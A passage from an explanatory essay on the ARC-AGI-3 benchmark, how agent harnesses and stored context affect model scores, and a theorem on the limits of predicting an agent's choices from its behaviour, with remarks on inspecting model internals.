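where h is the number of actions in a strong but not exceptional human attempt and a is the number the system took. If a person needs 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% and a system that takes 100 gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for doing better than people. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so a system that matches the human standard on three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%.

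People can solve all of the games only in the sense that at least two out of ten members of the public completed each one on the first attempt. A typical person would not score 100%, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

At the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, according to revised figures from April. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private games with two different harnesses, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the model each frame, carries out its chosen action and determines how much of its own past it can see.

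Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists results for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, on tests of coding, office work and robot control, but none for ARC-AGI-3. These models could still improve on the score of 62.7%, but hardly on 99.9%.

With the more favourable harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, which blind search could not do. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected that a system might solve the games but need far more exploration than people. This supports the view that the model has worked out the rules. However, the efficiency is only in actions, because the score doesn't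 count thinking. The run that scored 62.7% cost about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

One reason for caution about what the scores prove is that the games may be less unfamiliar than they look. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving an earlier set of ARC puzzles, used ARC's numbering of colours although the prompt didn't mention it, which suggests that it had trained on a lot of ARC material. After March, a developer could in principle have generated thousands of games similar to the public ones and trained on them. The differences between the public and private games make such training less useful but don't rule it out.

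The other reason is that a player can win the games with a predictive model. ARC Prize says the benchmark's task was to build "causal world models" and that Astra has done so. But it also says that the games are deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals, so a player that can predict the results of its own actions has what it needs to win. The games also have no separate test phase like AutumnBench's, so they test only whether the player can win.

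### Where the model of the game is kept

OpenAI had already complained, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them off, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stands to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support it.

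Resetting the counter in the two-box task to zero before each reading would impair its performance in the same way. Its rule for counting would be unchanged, but without a tally of earlier readings it could respond only to the latest one, so it would find the ball 80% of the time instead of nearly always.

Astra's weights, the numbers fixed by training, let it work out a new game but don't change while it plays, so anything it learns about that game has to be in its context, the text and reasoning it carries from one move to the next. With ARC Prize's standard harness, only the notes it writes are carried over. Astra's notes on one game include "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position and direction and that it is carrying nothing. Other notes list the lengths of mechanisms and the order in which to change them. Together, the notes contain a plan and a representation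 of the game's state that anyone can read without a probe. A tester could edit them, much as researchers edited Othello-GPT's board, to see whether Astra's next move fits the false position.

With the second harness, which keeps Astra's reasoning and compresses long conversations, the reasoning setting makes little difference.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
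|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes from the last row that the software mattered more than the amount of reasoning. That is true of these scores, but the headline overstates the harness's role, because the harness preserves what Astra has worked out and contains no knowledge of the games.

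Other harnesses do contain human knowledge. A team at Duke University built one while looking at three public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of another game from 0.0% to 97.1%. On yet another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The strategy people had built in helped only where it happened to fit. Strands Agents, a project that develops one such harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with an official score of 30.16%.

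In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote a program for finding its way, then added others for combat, for moving patrols, and for checking its predictions against what it observed. Part of its predictive model of the game was then in files outside the network, where an examiner who looked only at the network might never find it.

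A supporter of an internal-model account therefore has to say what counts as part of the system. The network alone can build models, while the network together with its notes and programs may have a model of the game. ARC Prize defends its standard harness because it treats every company's AI model alike and because a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. This is reasonable for comparing AI models with each other, but harder to defend for comparing them with people, because the human testers had no notepad but did remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

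### Two models behind the same behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an agent would do in conditions a tester has never seen. They suppose that the tester can watch the agent for as long as necessary, knows exactly what happened after each of its decisions, and can take for granted that it acts on a causal model. They also assume that the agent always chooses what it expects to be best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the tester observed it. They call such an agent "grounded".

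Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's outcome depends on the treatment, the patient's blood pressure and hidden factors. In a typical group of five patients, two have good blood pressure and three have poor, whichever treatment they get. The system and the tester both have the results in the first two rows of this table. Then doctors start using a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

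| Patients who do well | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 2 with good blood pressure | 1 | 2 |
| Of the 3 with poor blood pressure | 1 | 1 |
| Of those same 3 on the new drug, according to one model | 0 | 2 |
| Of those same 3 on the new drug, according to another model | 3 | 0 |

Both models fit everything anyone has observed. With the new drug, the first model predicts that A will help one patient in five and B will help four in five, so a system that had learned this model would choose B. The second predicts four in five for A and two in five for B, so a system that had learned it would choose A. The tester can't tell which model the system has learned.

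Bellot and colleagues prove how far the uncertainty goes. The drug doesn't affect the two patients who already had good blood pressure, but the results for the other three could be anything. In the worst case for B, none of the three does well on B and all three do well on A. B then helps two patients and A four. As a formula, with z for good blood pressure, the smallest possible advantage of B over A is

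P_B(z, does well) + P_A(z, does badly) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

In the best case for B, B helps all five patients and A helps only one, an advantage of 0.8. The range from −0.4 to 0.8 includes zero, so the tester can't rule out either choice.

Behaviour reveals more if the new condition was already common. Suppose nine in ten patients had good blood pressure from the start, and all nine did well on B but only four did well on A. The smallest possible advantage of B is then 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4, so the system has to choose B whatever it believes about the tenth patient. The theorem makes precise the familiar rule that a system's record is a better guide to its behaviour in conditions similar to those it has already faced.

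This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which recovers only a predictive model from an agent's choices. Bellot and colleagues assume the tester already has that model, and show that it doesn't determine what the agent expects when somebody else changes part of the world, or what the agent will then do. They also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal whether a system believes its decisions to be fair or harmful. Their assumptions make the tester's task easier than it would be in practice, because nobody can be sure that a real system has a causal model or that its beliefs about its own actions are correct.

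### What an examiner gains by looking inside

It may be dangerous to find out what the medical system would do by trying it on patients who take the new drug. A researcher with access to the system's internals can instead look for the activity that encodes blood pressure, change it from "poor" to "good" for a simulated patient, and see which treatment the system recommends. If the edit works as intended, it distinguishes two systems that have behaved identically in every case so far. Inspection has already helped researchers tell whether the taxi network trained on random walks had a bad map or had lost track of its position.

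But editing the encoding may not have the same effect as giving the patient the drug, because the drug might also change other facts that the system takes into account, such as the patient's pulse. If nothing in training depended on the difference between the two models, the system may not have learned either of them, and its answer after the edit could be an accident of training. Inspection also can't show which model is true, because it would only tell the researcher what the system predicts treatment A will do, and someone would still have to find out whether that prediction is right.

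Outsiders often can't look inside the strongest systems at all. ARC Prize, for example, can't see the reasoning that the second harness preserves for Astra. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize read 160 replays alongside the models' written reasoning, which gives a better idea of how a model played than the score does. But the written reasoning may leave out what determined a move. To check, a researcher would have to change the reasoning or the network's activity and see whether the move changes too.
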